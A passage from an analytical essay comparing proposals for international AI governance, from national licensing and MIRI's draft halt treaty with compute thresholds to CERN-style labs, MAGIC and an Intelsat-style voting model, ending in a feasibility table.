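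The financial precedent shows that this pressure works unevenly, because the United States can resist it in ways that a small country on the task force's blacklist cannot. In 2016 the task force rated the United States non-compliant on identifying who really owns companies, but no bank stopped dealing with New York. Congress passed a law on company ownership about four years later, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it.

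The same imbalance would be worse for AI. If the United States refused to take part, members would have to shut out American software and a growing share of other products, or exempt the country whose models matter most. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because the largest markets had joined from the start. The European Union might manage a ban limited to frontier models, but American threats were enough to delay a charge on ship fuel.

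Some campaigners propose national licensing without an international organisation. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to license frontier AI before training and before release, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants executives to face criminal liability for serious harm. None of this requires a treaty. If enough large markets licensed AI in similar ways, certification could later consist of governments recognising one another's licences, which is a smaller step than founding the whole scheme at once.

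### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They expect that building superintelligence with anything like present methods could kill everyone.

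The United States and China would lead a coalition whose rules would tighten with the size of a training run. Developers could freely conduct runs below 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to place it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

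These limits are very low. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the ceiling. Under the same assumptions as before (10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 40% achieved), 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The rule therefore leaves a wide safety margin against hidden clusters. It also applies to thousands of universities and ordinary firms, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ would affect a handful of companies.

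Better algorithms would erode this ceiling, like any other limit on computing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates of a tenfold fall in computing costs every two years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's run of 10²⁶ in

log₁₀(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) × 2 = 4 years

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part of their proposal because such research is hard to detect. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a whiteboard can come up with a better algorithm. Checking that nobody is working on one would mean interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and probably spying. The consultants of 1946 faced the same difficulty.

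The treaty would also let its members act against a non-member country that was heading for superintelligence, starting with measures such as sanctions and going as far as destroying the country's equipment. This provision is harsher than anything in the earlier cases except Baruch's penalties, and using it against a nuclear power would carry the same risk of war.

The order of steps would be less of a problem than it was for the Baruch Plan, since the United States and China could stop large training runs on the same day. But stopping would freeze the American lead, which China might resent, and the United States would give up the chance to extend it. Both would also lose a large expected economic gain. Governments would accept these losses only if they believed AI posed a serious risk of extinction, and none has adopted that view as policy. For a government that did believe it, the benefits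 would outweigh the costs by even more than they did for the United States under the Montreal Protocol. A halt looks like the least acceptable proposal for now, though its prospects would change the most if scientists came to agree about the risk.

### Building the models together

A level 6 body would own the computers and train the models itself. The plans differ mainly in whether anyone else could do the same.

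"CERN for AI" is the least precise label. For some Europeans it means a shared laboratory that would help them catch up with American companies. Ho and colleagues suggest a narrower version, an AI Safety Project that would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. States would contribute money but give up hardly any authority. However, companies might not let outsiders study their best models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

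CERN is a poor template for anything more ambitious. Its 1953 founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Members could easily agree to those terms because particle physics has little commercial or military value. Frontier AI models have considerable value of both kinds, and publishing one would let anyone remove its safeguards. CERN also runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

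Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the other extreme in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) One highly secure institution would develop advanced AI and share the benefits among its members, who would ban such work everywhere else. Of the AI proposals, it is closest to the Atomic Development Authority, and it has the same attraction that finding a rival project would be enough to establish a violation. The United States would have to close its companies' most valuable work or hand it over, and China would have to trust that the consortium was not in practice an American laboratory.

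Belfield's fourth institution falls between the two. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership. They would begin with a pilot project, increase funding if it went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. China might well see it as a continuation of the same race, with more countries working together against it.

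#### How Intelsat shared out its votes

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, looked for a version that the United States might accept and found a model in Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Countries began Intelsat in 1964 under interim terms. Each member's investment determined its share of the votes, and the American member, a company called Comsat, held 61% of them.

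Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the vote. Comsat held 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%, and Comsat needed the support of about a third of the remaining votes. The other members together held only 39% and could pass nothing without Comsat.

Permanent terms replaced these in 1973. Votes now followed each member's use of the system, and nobody could cast more than 40%. A major decision could pass in two ways:

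- at least four board members voted for it and held two-thirds of the votes between them, or
- all but three of the board members voted for it, whatever their share.

The first rule still let a member with 40% of the vote block a decision, because the others had only 60%. The second removed that power by letting any 24 members of a 27-member board overrule the United States, which therefore needed three allies to block a decision. A great power had thus accepted that it could be outvoted in a level 6 body, within a decade of founding it on terms that gave it a veto.

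Forethought would copy the early stage more than the later one. In its sketch, the United States would have just over half of the votes, the largest decisions would need a two-thirds majority, and China would stay out at first. American allies would have real influence only when they voted together, but that is more influence than they have over OpenAI or Google now.

The United States had stronger reasons to share satellites than it has to share AI. A satellite call from New York to Paris needed a ground station in France and the cooperation of the French telephone service, so a purely American system could have reached few people overseas. American AI companies can sell to the world without partners. They depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make their chips, but they can buy those chips, and allies would have to threaten to withhold them before they could bargain for votes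 in an international AI body.

Intelsat also shows that a shared monopoly can end once its strongest member loses interest. Members had promised not to set up rival systems that would seriously damage it, but in 1984 President Reagan decided that private competitors were in the national interest, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. The Soviet Union did not join in the early decades and ran a separate network, Intersputnik. Separate satellite systems could coexist without much harm, but a race between two projects to build superintelligence would defeat one of the main reasons for having a joint project.

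### How the proposers answer the charge of unrealism

Few of these authors claim that governments would accept their plans today. Belfield thinks the path may take decades, says policymakers need not commit soon, and points out that the IAEA began with small reactors. He is right that the agency grew, but it took about forty years to get from the Statute to the Additional Protocol. Frontier AI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, with a 10,000-fold increase in computing by his figures.

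He also responds to the charge that a chip agreement would be hostile to China. He argues that existing export controls already cut China off, and that an agreement would at least describe how a country could regain access. This is a fair point about the agreement's text, but China would also have to believe that the United States would honour it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist. They want a workable draft ready in case it appears, and they think theirs would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Earlier crises suggest that it helps to have a draft ready, though a short, modest one is better than a complete plan like that of 1946. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of political feasibility, so their MAGIC proposal describes an institution without explaining how governments would come to create it.

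Ho and colleagues are the most cautious. They list how to persuade states to join as an open problem and doubt that adequate monitoring could work across major geopolitical divides, though they think the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Forethought's approach addresses the difficulty of persuading states to join more directly than the others do, because it starts from what the strongest state might want. However, the resulting body would leave most of the control where it already is.

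In the table, consent means that of the United States and China in early December 2026, and the verdict is on whether the proposed body could start work with its planned powers in the next few years.

| Proposal | Level | Consent | What the pivotal states would lose and gain | Can outsiders check compliance? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian institution | 2 and 3, perhaps 4 | Neither signed the first list | Little loss, modest gain | Only with companies' help | Plausible as a forum with standards, unlikely with inspectors |
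| IAEA for AI, with a chip agreement | 4 and 5 | United States opposed, China left out at first | Secrecy, for little gain unless both join | Large clusters partly, other work poorly | Unlikely, fair after a bilateral deal |
| Certification of countries | 5 | United States opposed, China untested | Freedom to regulate loosely, for fewer conflicting rules | Laws yes, their enforcement partly | Unlikely worldwide, possible among willing markets |
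| Halt treaty | 5 | Neither | Most of AI's expected growth, for protection from a disputed danger | Chips partly, research hardly at all | Very unlikely unless both governments change their view of the risk |
| Shared laboratory for safety research | 6, without a monopoly | Hardly needed | Money, for shared knowledge | Little to check | Plausible, if companies give it models to study |
| MAGIC | 6, with a monopoly | Neither | Their leading companies' main work, for a share in one project | As for the halt treaty | Very unlikely |
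| Intelsat-style consortium | 6, led by the United States | United States untested, China left out at first | United States: some control, for allies' money and support | Partners see inside, China does not | Unlikely while American companies can build alone |
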